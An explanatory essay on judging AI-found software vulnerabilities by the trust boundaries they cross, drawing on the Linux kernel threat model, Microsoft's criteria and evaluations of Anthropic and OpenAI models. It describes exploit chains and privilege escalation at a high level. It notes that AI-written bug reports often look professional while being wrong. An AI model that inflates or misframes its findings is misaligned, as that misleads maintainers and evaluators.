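# Grading AI-Found Vulnerabilities by the Trust Boundaries They Cross

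## What a trust boundary is and why it matters for counting AI-found bugs

A software bug is anything a program does that its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a misplaced button, a sum rounded the wrong way, or a crash when someone types a letter instead of a number. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do something the software's security rules are meant to prevent, such as reading another person's messages or running commands on a stranger's computer.

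AI systems now search software for bugs and report thousands of them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts 89,749 new entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. AI companies, governments and security teams use totals of AI-found bugs as evidence of how dangerous a model is, or how useful it is to defenders. But such a total can combine very different bugs. Some let anyone on the internet take over a server, while others work only for a person who already runs the server and could have done the same damage from an ordinary menu. Telling them apart requires knowing where the software separates people with different rights.

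### A web shop and its boundaries

A small web shop might have three kinds of users. Visitors can browse the catalogue and look up a parcel without logging in. Customers have accounts that hold their addresses and past orders. A single administrator sets prices, reads every order and issues refunds. For each request, the shop's server has to check who sent it and whether that person is allowed to have what they requested.

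A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or control passes between parties with different rights, and where the system has to check what crosses. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. The program uses checks to let data cross safely. Examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the line between the public internet and a private network, and the line between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of an operating system. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* adds the line around the parts of a system that only administrators can reach.

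A threat model states which attackers and actions a system defends against, and which it does not. The shop's might forbid visitors from reading customers' data, and customers from reading each other's data or changing prices, while allowing the administrator to do all of this. Giving the administrator these powers is a sensible decision, since somebody has to be able to issue refunds. Large projects publish similar decisions. The Linux kernel's developers, for instance, guarantee in their threat model that one ordinary user can keep files private from another, and they leave it to administrators to choose who receives extra powers.

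The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send data to a system or act on it. In the shop, it includes the search box, the login form and the parcel lookup. Some people can reach more of it than others, so OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* advises reviewers of web software to match each type of user to the entry points and to look hardest at the two extremes, anonymous visitors and highly privileged administrators. A precondition is anything that must be true before an attacker can use a flaw, such as the attacker having an account, the system having an unusual setting, or an administrator clicking on a link.

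### One error in three places

Suppose the shop's programmer writes a routine that takes an order number and returns the buyer's name, address and purchases, but forgets to check whether the person asking may see that order. The consequences depend on which page uses the routine.

| Page with the missing check | Precondition | Orders the person could already read | What the error adds |
|---|---|---|---|
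| Parcel lookup, open to every visitor | None | None | Every customer's orders |
| Order history in a customer's account | A customer login | Their own | Every other customer's orders |
| Order screen in the administrator's area | The administrator's login | All of them | Nothing |

All three pages contain the same mistake, the same check would fix it on each, and a tool that looks for missing checks could flag all three with equal confidence. On the parcel page, though, the mistake lets a complete stranger cross the boundary around customers' data. On the account page, the stranger must first become a customer, which is a small obstacle if anyone can register in a minute but a real one if the shop sells only to vetted trade buyers. In the administrator's area, the boundary is the login, which the administrator passed legitimately before the faulty code ran.

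"Nothing" in the last row is correct only while everyone with that login has full rights. The owner might later hire a packer whose login opens the same area but should show only today's parcels. The same bug would then let the packer see every order the shop has ever taken, so a harmless bug would become a vulnerability without any change to the code.

Real shop software shows the same pattern, though less clearly. In August 2026, Adobe (2026) published fixes for seven flaws in Adobe Commerce and Magento Open Source, two programs that run online shops. Five were incorrect authorization flaws, in which a check of what someone may do is missing or faulty. On CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10, Adobe gave 9.1 to one that anyone could exploit without logging in, 7.6 to one that required a login, and 2.7 to one that required administrator rights.

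These are separate flaws with different effects, so the attacker's starting position cannot explain the whole drop. Another flaw that required no login scored 7.5, slightly below the one that required a login, and another that only administrators could use scored 6.8. Adobe also counted the 2.7 flaw as a vulnerability and listed its effect as privilege escalation, which suggests that some administrators could gain a right their role did not carry, as in the packer's case. A grader who reads "requires an administrator" should find out what the administrator gains before settling on a grade.

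### Who names a flaw and who fixes it

A maintainer is a person or team that is responsible for a software project and decides what to fix. People who find a flaw usually report it to the maintainer first, whether or not they used an AI system. If the flaw becomes public, it may receive a CVE record, a public entry that gives the vulnerability an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, are allowed to assign these identifiers. Many are companies that make the affected software, and others are research groups, national response teams and firms that run reward schemes for finders.

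Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and an increase in an attacker's access is one of the listed examples of impact. By that rule, the bug on the administrator's order screen should not receive a record. But the rule is a recommendation, so CNAs can use their judgement, and another rule advises them to agree when a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability. A CVE record is therefore evidence that an authorised organisation judged a flaw to be a vulnerability, but it does not measure the flaw's importance. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made this point at the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-found vulnerabilities, saying that a record identifies a flaw but does not establish whether anyone should fix it first.

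Participants at the forum also said they now receive bugs framed as vulnerabilities, findings with no demonstrated security impact, and findings that ignore the product's threat model. Several added that obviously careless AI-written reports are disappearing, and that reports often look professional even when they are wrong. Good prose used to be a weak sign of a careful finder, but triage teams can no longer rely on it.

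### What a capability evaluation tries to learn

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, in this case finding or exploiting software flaws. Evaluators want to know what someone using the model could achieve against systems that other people defend, but they can only estimate this using tasks they can set and grade. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own narrow set. A count of bugs found in real software is somewhat more direct evidence, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a proposal for testing models on real systems, points out that discovering a vulnerability is not the same as demonstrating an attack with an objective.

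These results affect decisions about developing and releasing models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model of "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model of "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, met this standard, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the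 company had concluded that Astra did meet the standard. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to open its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

Crossing trust boundaries was central to the expert-led tests behind that conclusion. In one, opening a web file in a hardened browser ran commands on the computer itself, outside the browser's sandbox, which restricts what code can do even after an attacker controls it. In another, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an unprivileged user into root, the account with full control. Bugs that only root could trigger would not have supported the same conclusion, no matter how many there were or how hard they were to find.

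### Two ways to get a grade wrong

A grader can credit a model for a flaw that gives an attacker no new abilities. Raymond (2026), a veteran Windows developer at Microsoft, describes receiving such a report in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. It warned that an attacker could switch off two security features by editing certain settings. The warning was accurate, but only administrators can edit those settings, which exist so that they can decide the security policy. Raymond compares the complaint to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

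That report was an easy case because it contained no bug. An older post under the same heading, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Raymond, 2010), discusses a real bug, a memory error in a kernel driver that only an administrator can trigger. Raymond says the bug needs fixing but is not a security bug, because an administrator already controls the machine. Microsoft takes the same position in its criteria for issuing Windows security updates, where it says that the step from administrator to kernel is not a security boundary.

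Giving a model undeserved credit for bugs makes it look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. A company might then delay its release, or keep it from defenders, because of bugs that attackers have no use for. A company selling the model as a security tool can also advertise the inflated count. Comparisons between models become misleading too, because a model that finds five hundred bugs only an administrator can exploit will rank above one that finds five bugs that let outsiders in. Defenders mostly lose staff time, because they work on the system with the longest bug list instead of the most exposed one.

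It makes sense for a company that owns its code and releases updates often to fix every bug, including the small one on the shop's order screen, without debating whether an attacker could use it. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One came close to recommending this approach at the CVE Program's forum, where he observed that the debate can take engineers longer than the repair. But the approach doesn't help someone judging the model, because a count of repairs doesn't separate vulnerabilities from other bugs.

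The opposite mistake is to dismiss a flaw that attackers can use. Ray is an open-source framework for spreading AI computations over many machines, and one flaw in it gives access to computing power and sensitive data on exposed installations. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* records that the vendor disputed the flaw, arguing that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. The argument has some merit within such a network, where anyone who can reach Ray is someone the operator chose to let in, much like the administrator in the shop. But many operators had exposed their Ray servers, and a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 used the flaw against organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharma. Attackers used it again in November 2025. By then, researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand earlier, according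 to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

A grader who relied only on the vendor's statement would have marked the flaw as harmless while attackers were using it. Some at Microsoft reserve the term "security boundary" for a trust boundary that the company has robustly defended over a long period. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objects to the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it. The Ray case supports that objection. It is sounder to grade the flaw conditionally, as crossing a boundary wherever outsiders can reach the server. The number of exposed servers shows how often that condition holds.

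Graders can also leave a working attack out of the count by dismissing its flaws one at a time. In the Linux kernel's threat model, a bug that permits one violation only after another has already succeeded is merely a weakness. That rule is fair for a single bug, but Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys warned at the forum that weaknesses can matter more in combination, and both of Astra's results came from chains of flaws. A grader who has the whole chain should judge it from the point where the attacker starts.

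Wrongly dismissing real vulnerabilities leads a company to release a model with safeguards too weak for what users can do with it, and leads operators to leave servers open. Counting worthless findings does not offset this mistake in a total, because a hundred of them do not make up for one missed way in. In September 2026, Adobe (2026) issued an update for its online shop software to fix a single critical flaw that attackers were already using.

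Grading therefore follows a fixed order. The grader first finds out what the software's developers promise to defend, records where the attacker starts and which preconditions apply, and asks whether the flaw depends on an input or role that the software trusts by design. The grader uses these answers to reach a boundary verdict: the flaw crosses a boundary by default, crosses one only under stated conditions, crosses none, or can't be judged from the public record. The grader then rates severity, checks who confirmed the finding, and only after that considers what a total of such findings shows.

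## Finding out what the software promises to defend

A grader starts with the software's security policy. Some projects publish a threat model, others describe what they accept on the page where finders send reports, and some companies publish their rules for deciding what to patch. The grader looks for a promise that the finding would break. A bug that lets any user read any other user's files breaks a promise that the developers of nearly every operating system make, while a bug that lets an administrator crash the machine usually breaks none. If the finding breaks a promise, the grader checks the policy's exclusions, and then the exceptions to those exclusions, which are easy to miss. It also helps to record the policy's date, because developers revise these policies, and the same finding can count as a vulnerability under one version but not another.

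### What the Linux kernel's developers promise

The Linux kernel has a security team that receives reports privately, so that developers can prepare a fix before attackers learn of a flaw. By spring 2026, automated tools were driving up the number of reports. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, wrote that most of the bugs reaching the team were ordinary ones, mislabelled because finders did not know what the kernel defends. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, therefore proposed a written threat model. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged it on 15 May, six days after Tarreau posted the final version. Jonathan Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation, explained the hurry by writing that "some of the bug reporters might actually read and pay attention to it" (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026).

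Tarreau also added a test to the kernel's guide for reporting security bugs. Before writing to the security team, a finder should consider whether the issue "actually crosses a trust boundary" on a correctly configured production system. The same passage says to report privately only urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, but that condition only determines where a report should go. A bug can cross a boundary without being urgent, so a grader should apply the boundary test here and consider urgency when rating severity.

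The promises fall into two groups and hold by default on common processors. The first group separates users from each other. Under the Linux kernel's threat model, each user's stored files, data in memory, running programs, and messages sent between programs or over the network are private.

The second group concerns capabilities, which are pieces of the administrator's power that Linux can grant separately. A user without elevated capabilities may not alter the kernel's memory or settings, change how other users see the file system, grant capabilities they do not hold, or bring the machine down. Changing the network configuration or intercepting other users' traffic requires a capability called CAP_NET_ADMIN, and watching what other users' programs are doing requires CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

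Many Linux systems let an ordinary user create a user namespace, a private environment in which that user holds every capability. Inside it the user can do things that look like administration, but the effects are supposed to stay there. An ordinary user may therefore be able to trigger a bug that is reported as requiring the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN. If the user can do so from a private namespace and change something outside it, the bug breaks the kernel developers' promise.

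### What they leave out

The threat model has a longer list of problems that the developers do not treat as vulnerabilities. Most of the exclusions that matter for AI-found bugs include a condition that brings a finding back into scope.

| Exclusion | What the kernel's developers leave out | What brings it back in |
|---|---|---|
| Excess initial privileges | Actions by a user who already holds the rights needed for them, and anything root does outside a private namespace | For users with capabilities, the action crosses a further boundary |
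| Malicious file system images | Bugs that appear when someone attaches a corrupted or crafted disk image | The developers of that file system have documented it as hardened against hostile input |
| Physical access | Attacks that require handling the machine or altering its hardware | The system uses technology meant to stop such attacks, such as hardware that limits which memory a device can reach |
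| Hardening failures | Ways round an extra layer of protection | Someone demonstrates a path from the bypass to an exploit |
| Pointer leaks | Disclosure of addresses in the kernel's memory | No stated exception, though finders must report the leaks and developers must fix them |

Excluded bugs can still be real, and developers may still fix them. The kernel developers ask finders to report excluded problems wherever the kernel could do better, and they treat these as regular bugs. A grader who writes "crosses no boundary" next to such a finding is therefore not saying that the finder is wrong.

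The developers also exclude problems that occur only in emulators, only with debugging features switched on, or only on combinations of hardware that nobody owns. Automated tools often work under these conditions. A tool can use a debugging feature to notice a memory error that also happens on ordinary machines, and that error stays in scope, so the grader has to find out whether the feature caused the bug or only revealed it.

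The text has changed since May, when Tarreau wrote that bugs from crafted disk images were "generally" not security bugs. The developers later dropped "generally" and made disk images part of a broader exclusion, which covers any device or storage medium that violates the specification its driver was written for. The exclusion now includes devices that report values outside their documented range, which the May text did not mention. Someone comparing two models tested at different times should grade both sets of findings against the same version.

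### Arguments over where to draw the line

Tarreau's first draft, from April 2026, was one long paragraph based on the general principle that a bug does not count if the finder must first undermine the system under attack. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, liked the list in *Documentation* but wanted it in a separate file, because different parts of the kernel follow different rules. His example was USB, whose rules differ from those for PCI, the standard for expansion cards. Tarreau feared that nobody would open a second file. Kroah-Hartman replied that AI tools are good at following links, and Tarreau asked him not to forget "the minority of humble humans still sending honest reports".

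They also had to decide what to do about malicious USB devices. Kroah-Hartman said that only the Android team cared about them, and that groups who want a stricter threat model should send patches that implement it. Demi Marie Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that the team behind Chrome OS, Google's laptop system, cares too, and that tools such as Cellebrite's, which extract data from phones, commonly attack the kernel through USB. Obenour suggested sending such reports to the Chrome OS and Android security teams, who would fix the bugs faster. Tarreau answered that the new document could at least help distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, notice where they promise more than the kernel does.

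An earlier dispute shows how wide that gap can be. CVE-2025-0927 was a flaw in the kernel's code for HFS+, a file system from Apple. The kernel's security team rejected the CVE record because the kernel is designed to let only administrators mount an HFS+ disk (attach it so that its files become available). The team applied this rule even where an administrator or distribution had delegated that power to others. Ubuntu, a widely used distribution, had delegated it by letting people at the machine mount such disks. According to Obenour (2025), in *Linux kernel*, an Ubuntu user could exploit the flaw to become root without any administrator rights.

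Obenour thought the kernel's developers would have accepted a different description of the same facts, in which Ubuntu exposes itself to crafted disks by letting local users mount untrusted ones. In that description, the vulnerability is in Ubuntu's configuration, and the fix is to stop unprivileged mounting or move it out of the kernel. This is a reasonable way to assign the work, but it does not change what an attacker on Ubuntu could do. A grader should record that the flaw crosses a boundary when the distribution lets ordinary users mount HFS+ disks.

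Chrome OS's threat model is broader than Ubuntu's. The Chrome OS security team told Obenour that it includes an attacker who corrupts the machine's writable storage to run code after a restart. A file system bug that the kernel's developers would treat as routine could therefore defeat Chrome OS's verified boot, which checks at each start that nobody has altered the system.

The kernel's developers have practical reasons for refusing the stricter promise. In *Unprivileged filesystem mounts* (2025), a thread on a kernel mailing list, one developer wrote that companies pay for faster file systems but that none had been willing to invest in hardening them against malicious images. Another argued that the kernel cannot detect every kind of tampering without cryptographic checks, and blamed desktop systems that mount any disk as soon as someone plugs it in. The argument on the users' side was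 that people need to open disks they don't trust, so somebody must either fix the code or tightly sandbox it. If nobody will pay for that hardening, promising safety would mislead users more than the exclusion does.

Kernel developers have not yet agreed on a threat model for some parts of the kernel. In July 2026 they discussed patches for virtio-mem, a driver that lets a host computer adjust the memory of a virtual machine running on it. The patches made the driver check values that the host reports. One participant, Carlos Bilbao, said that Anthropic's Claude had taken only a few minutes to find two examples of missing checks, but another developer called such checks "silly".

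Both reactions make sense, because they assume different attackers. The host normally controls the virtual machine completely, so it gains nothing by sending bad values. In confidential computing, though, customers rent machines whose owner they do not trust, and the virtual machine has to protect itself from the host. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *virtio-mem*, asked the driver's developers to "pick one" so that others would know how to handle the incoming reports. Until they do, a grader can only say that such a finding crosses no boundary on an ordinary virtual machine and may cross one in confidential computing.

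In the same message, Kroah-Hartman set out the previously unwritten rule for USB. The kernel treats a device as untrusted until a driver takes control of it, and the driver does the same during its initial check. Once that check succeeds, the kernel generally trusts the device, and each maintainer decides whether to add further checks. Whether a bug in a USB driver crosses a trust boundary can therefore depend on when the device misbehaves. A grader who reads only the main document would miss these stages.

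No policy will answer every question, and the people who wrote it may not want it to. In June 2026 a reader, Askar Safin, pointed out that the kernel's promise of a "fair share" of resources could turn any imperfect scheduling into a security bug. Kroah-Hartman answered that "this isn't a legal document" and asked for reasonable judgement. But he gave firm answers on some cases, confirming that an ordinary user who can crash the system has found a security bug, while one who exhausts the memory because nobody set a limit has found a problem for the distribution. Searching for exchanges like this one can help when a policy's wording leaves a finding in doubt.

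### Reading one published claim against the policy

In April 2026, Anthropic described what its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. Under the heading "Kernel logic vulnerabilities", *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives one example from Linux, a way around kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). KASLR places the kernel's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker who can overwrite memory to hit something useful. The bypass works because the kernel deliberately reveals a pointer, an address in its own memory, to ordinary programs.

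The kernel's threat model covers this case almost word for word. Leaks of kernel addresses "are not vulnerabilities", although finders must report them and developers must fix them. The exclusion for hardening failures also applies, since it covers ways around address randomisation that have no demonstrated exploit. Taken alone, the finding crosses no boundary, because a program that learns an address cannot yet read another user's files or change anything in the kernel.

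Carlini and colleagues can't fairly be blamed for ignoring a document that Torvalds merged five weeks after their post appeared. But the kernel's developers did not invent the exclusion in response to the post. Tarreau's April draft already listed local bypasses of address randomisation among the things that are not security bugs. Microsoft takes a similar view of the same protection in Windows and does not issue security updates for bypasses by default. Two unrelated groups of developers have made the same exclusion, which makes it harder to dismiss as one project's quirk.

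Such a leak can still matter as part of a larger attack. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. In one, it bypassed KASLR, read an important structure in memory, wrote to memory the kernel had already freed, and gained root privileges. That chain crosses the boundary between an ordinary user and the administrator, and it deserves credit as a whole. The deliberately revealed pointer would earn a share of the credit for any chain that used it, but the post does not connect it to any of the chains it describes.

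Some doubt remains because Anthropic has withheld the details. In July 2026 the post still contained only a cryptographic hash of its report, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic did not alter it. If the report shows that the leak exposes more than an address, the grade should change. For now the entry should read "crosses none, on the published description", with a note that the developers would want to fix the leak.

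### Microsoft's line between administrator and kernel

Under its criteria for issuing Windows security updates, Microsoft intends to release an update only if a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough, although it reserves the right to make exceptions. A flaw that Microsoft declines to fix may still cross a boundary but not be severe enough, so the grader has to find out which criterion it failed to meet.

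Microsoft's criteria name ten boundaries, including those between the network and the computer, between one user and another, between a website and the rest of the machine, and between a virtual machine and its neighbours. Anything Microsoft does not name is by default not a boundary. The Windows document is therefore easier to apply than the Linux one, because a grader can look for the crossed boundary in a list. But a component may be missing from the list either because Microsoft decided to exclude it or because Microsoft did not consider it.

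Microsoft puts the step from administrator to kernel on a separate list of things that people commonly mistake for boundaries, because administrators can already turn off protections or remove updates. Its severity guidance likewise treats a memory error that only administrators can reach as a reliability problem. A third list contains what the company calls defence-in-depth features, such as KASLR, which make attacks harder but are not guaranteed to stop them.

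Items can move between these lists. User Account Control is the Windows prompt that asks for permission before a program uses administrator rights. Google Project Zero recounts that Microsoft downgraded it to a security feature after it turned out not to be a firm barrier, and then stopped treating bypass fixes as a priority. Microsoft later built a successor, Administrator Protection, and fixed every flaw that Project Zero reported in it. Researchers who found equally clever bypasses for the two mechanisms could therefore have seen very different responses. This is a reason not to measure a finder's skill by a vendor's patch count.

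In 2023, the security company Avast found the North Korean hacking group Lazarus using a previously unknown Windows flaw to cross the line between administrator and kernel. The flaw, CVE-2024-21338, was in a driver for AppLocker, a feature that restricts which programs may run. The attackers already had elevated rights on the targeted machines before they used it. Vojtěšek writes in *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* that an attacker with kernel access can disrupt security software and hide files, programs and network traffic. Avast reported the flaw in August 2023, and Microsoft patched it in February 2024. Microsoft's first advisory did not mention that attackers were using the flaw, but the company added this later, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows Zero-Day Exploited by North Korean Hackers in Rootkit Attack*.

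Capable attackers spent effort on a step that Microsoft does not promise to prevent. An administrator can do almost anything on a Windows machine but may struggle to do it unnoticed, and Jan Vojtěšek of Avast thinks stealth was the main motive. Lazarus had previously taken the same step by installing drivers with known flaws. Defenders can detect those drivers, whereas the AppLocker driver comes with Windows.

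The patch does not clearly show that Microsoft departed from its own criteria. Vojtěšek calls the flaw "admin-to-kernel" because Lazarus used it that way, but notes that "local service-to-kernel" would be more accurate. Local service is an account for background programs. It has fewer rights than an administrator and could reach the flaw directly. Microsoft promises to keep processes without administrator rights out of the kernel, so patching was arguably consistent with its criteria, although Vojtěšek thinks the flaw "may only barely meet" them. The flaw therefore crosses a boundary that Microsoft recognises if the attacker controls a local service process, but not if the attacker is already an administrator.

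Policies differ on attackers who have physical access to the hardware. The Linux developers mostly exclude them. Microsoft intends to fix flaws in BitLocker, its disk encryption, which should keep data unreadable when a device is switched off. Its threat model therefore includes a thief with a stolen laptop. Trusted Firmware-A's *Generic Threat Model* covers low-level software for Arm processors and includes attackers who use common equipment to connect to debugging signals or read external memory chips. It excludes those who rewire a chip with an ion beam, and Trusted Firmware-A also excludes attacks that infer secrets from power consumption. A grader can therefore exclude most Linux kernel findings that require physical access, but for firmware the grader also has to ask what equipment the attacker would need.

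### When a project has no policy

Many smaller projects have never written down what they defend, so the grader has to reconstruct it from the manual, the default settings and how people normally use the software. A data-flow diagram is a good way to begin. It shows the people and outside systems that use the software, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and arrows for the data moving between them. The grader then marks each trust boundary as a line across the arrows that pass through it.

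Suppose a hiking club runs a photo gallery on its own server. Members upload pictures through a web page, and a web program saves them to a folder. A second program, which can write anywhere on the server, reads the folder and makes small previews. The club's treasurer, who runs the server, keeps the gallery's settings in a file that nobody else can edit.

The arrow from a member's browser to the web program clearly crosses a boundary. The arrow from the folder to the preview program also crosses one, even though both ends are on the same server, because members chose the contents of the pictures and the preview program has far more power than they do. Inspecting only the web page would miss this second crossing. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which a computer's owner uses a word processor to open a file from a USB drive that someone found in a car park. The file crosses a boundary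 because a stranger may have written it.

The arrow from the settings file to the web program does not cross a boundary, because the treasurer controls both ends. It would cross one if the club let members edit some of the settings.

Once the lines are drawn, the grader can go through the types of threat at each one. STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft, lists six types and is named after their initials. Trusted Firmware-A's developers use it to sort the threats in their threat model.

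| Threat | What it means | Example in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger uploads pictures as a member |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | One member replaces another's picture |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A member deletes an album and leaves no record |
| Information disclosure | Reading data without permission | A stranger opens a private album |
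| Denial of service | Stopping others from using the system | One picture crashes the preview program for everyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights | A picture makes the preview program run a member's commands |

Suppose an AI system then reports two crashes, one from a malformed picture and one from a malformed settings file. Both look like denial of service. The picture crash crosses a trust boundary, because any member could use it to stop previews for the whole club. The settings file crash does not, because the treasurer could already stop the gallery by switching it off.

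STRIDE categorizes kinds of harm, which is not enough alone to determine whether an attacker has gained anything. For instance, the kernel pointer in Anthropic's post would count as information disclosure, but the kernel's developers do not consider it a vulnerability. The checklist is most useful for noticing effects that a report leaves out, such as a crash that also lets a member overwrite files.

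A reconstructed threat model is weaker evidence than a published one, so the grader should note when a grade relies on one. The grader can record the most important assumption, such as "only the treasurer edits the settings", and ask the maintainer whether it is right. If the maintainer does not answer and the manual supports two readings, a conditional verdict is better than picking the reading that makes the AI model look stronger or weaker.

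### Can a vendor define its problems away?

If developers decide what counts as a vulnerability, they can make their record look better by promising less. Gabriel Landau of the security company Elastic makes a version of this complaint about Windows in *Forget vulnerable drivers*. In September 2022 Landau reported two flaws that together gave an administrator access to the kernel. Microsoft replied that the attacks required administrator rights and closed the case, and more than eleven months later it had patched neither flaw. Landau finds this inconsistent, because Microsoft also maintains a list of flawed drivers that Windows blocks to stop administrators from using them to alter the kernel. Researchers at SafeBreach, another security company, similarly objected that Microsoft's narrow definition does not account for malicious software that has obtained administrator rights, according to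 SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*.

Landau is right that the step into the kernel matters to attackers, as the Lazarus case confirms, but that does not mean Microsoft should call it a boundary. Vojtěšek, who welcomed the patch for CVE-2024-21338, argues that attackers can still get into the kernel by installing a flawed driver, so promising to stop them would give users a false sense of security. A company can sensibly work on a defence for years before it is good enough to promise. The drawback is that customers may not realise their security software depends on a protection that Microsoft does not guarantee.

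If graders ignored vendors' policies, each would apply their own threat model, which would be no more objective, and a company that wanted its AI system to look impressive could choose a generous one. A published policy usually predates the finding, so neither the finder nor the vendor can tailor it to the case. If a vendor narrows its policy after receiving a report, the grader should use the version in force when the finder sent the report and mention the change.

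The objection is stronger when the vendor's product contradicts its policy. If a company tells customers to let only administrators mount disks but ships a system that lets everyone do it, the exclusion is meaningless for most users. The default settings are then better evidence than the written policy of what the software has to defend. When someone other than the vendor chose the settings, as Ubuntu did with the kernel's file systems, the grader can keep the kernel developers' verdict and add a separate one for Ubuntu.

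## Recording where the attacker starts

After working out what the developers promise to defend, the grader writes down everything an attacker must already have to use the flaw. It helps to do this before reading closely about the damage, because "runs commands on the server" sounds alarming whoever can do it, and a grader who starts there tends to treat the conditions as minor details. The grader should also describe the account the attacker needs, because a label such as "low privileges" covers very different accounts.

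### What belongs on the list

Network position is the place the attacker's data has to come from, such as anywhere on the internet, a company's internal network or the affected computer itself. Sometimes the victim connects to the attacker. For example, Anthropic's (2026) public list of flaws that its Claude models found includes one in libssh2, a library that programs use to connect to remote computers. The harmful data comes from the remote computer, so the attacker has to run a server and get a victim to connect to it.

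An attacker who needs no login to exploit a flaw may still need a particular position on the network. In August 2026 the security firm Calif described three attacks on the kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. All three work before any login, but the attacker must be able to reach the same network port for each. Calif says FreeBSD decided to document the problem rather than fix it. How much these attacks matter to an operator depends on who can reach that port.

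The grader checks whether the flaw works with the default settings and, if it doesn't, who would change them and why. One entry on Anthropic's list affects the web server nginx only when it uses an optional file-management module with a particular directive. The two Linux attacks that Carlini and colleagues explain in most detail in their post on Claude Mythos Preview need the capability CAP_NET_ADMIN, which they call a non-default configuration. The grader still has to ask whether holding that capability inside a private namespace would be enough.

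Some flaws can be exploited only if the victim does something. Several entries on Anthropic's list concern LibreOffice, an office suite, and involve someone opening a crafted document. People open documents from strangers every day, so this requirement limits an attacker only slightly. It would limit the attacker more if the victim also had to click through a warning.

The attacker may also need certain information, such as the order numbers a stranger would need to misuse the web shop's parcel lookup. A stranger can easily guess them if the shop numbers its orders 1001, 1002, 1003, but long random numbers would make the same flaw nearly useless to someone who has never seen an order number.

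When a flaw has several routes, each needs its own line. If one route requires an account on the machine and another requires an open network port, readers couldn't tell from a single entry like "account or network access, some configurations" which conditions go together.

### Measuring how much an attacker can reach

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, was one of the first researchers to put a number on the attack surface. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003), he advised customers to install only the features they needed, which leaves less code open to future attacks. To compare versions of Windows, Howard listed 17 features that attackers often used, such as open network connections, enabled guest accounts and files with weak access rules. The relative attack surface quotient (RASQ) is the sum of the counts of these features on a system, each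 weighted by how attractive the feature is to attackers. Howard calculated it for seven versions of Windows, and later added three more features to the list with Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing.

The RASQ can show that one version of Windows has fewer openings for attack than another as installed. A grader can also use Howard's list as a reminder of what to check. For example, requiring a login barely restricts attackers if the guest account is enabled. But the weights are based on Howard's judgement and would be hard for others to reproduce, and the RASQ contains no information about any particular bug.

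Microsoft nevertheless used such a figure to market Windows Server 2003. At the launch, its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced "60 percent less attack surface area by default" than in an old version of Windows NT. Coffee (2003), in *Lets Get Below the Surface of IT Measurements*, pointed out that the number seems to imply a smaller chance of a successful attack, and asked what the target was and what the attacks were. Closing six out of ten openings prevents fewer than 60% of attacks if most attackers were using the other four.

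Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, at Carnegie Mellon University, later developed a metric that relies less on knowledge of Windows. It covers three kinds of resource: entry and exit points, which are the routines through which data enters or leaves a program; channels, such as network connections; and untrusted data items, such as files that the program reads and other people can write. Each resource contributes

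damage potential ÷ effort

to the total. For a routine, damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort on the access rights that an attacker needs to reach it. The attack surface is then a set of three sums, one for each kind of resource.

Suppose a program has two routines that run as root, and an analyst assigns root a damage value of 5. Anyone can use the first routine, so its effort value is 1. Only administrators can use the second, so its effort value is 5. Each routine contributes its damage value divided by its effort value, which is 5 ÷ 1 = 5 for the open routine and 5 ÷ 5 = 1 for the administrators' routine. If the developers put an ordinary login with an effort value of 3 in front of the open routine, its contribution drops to about 1.7.

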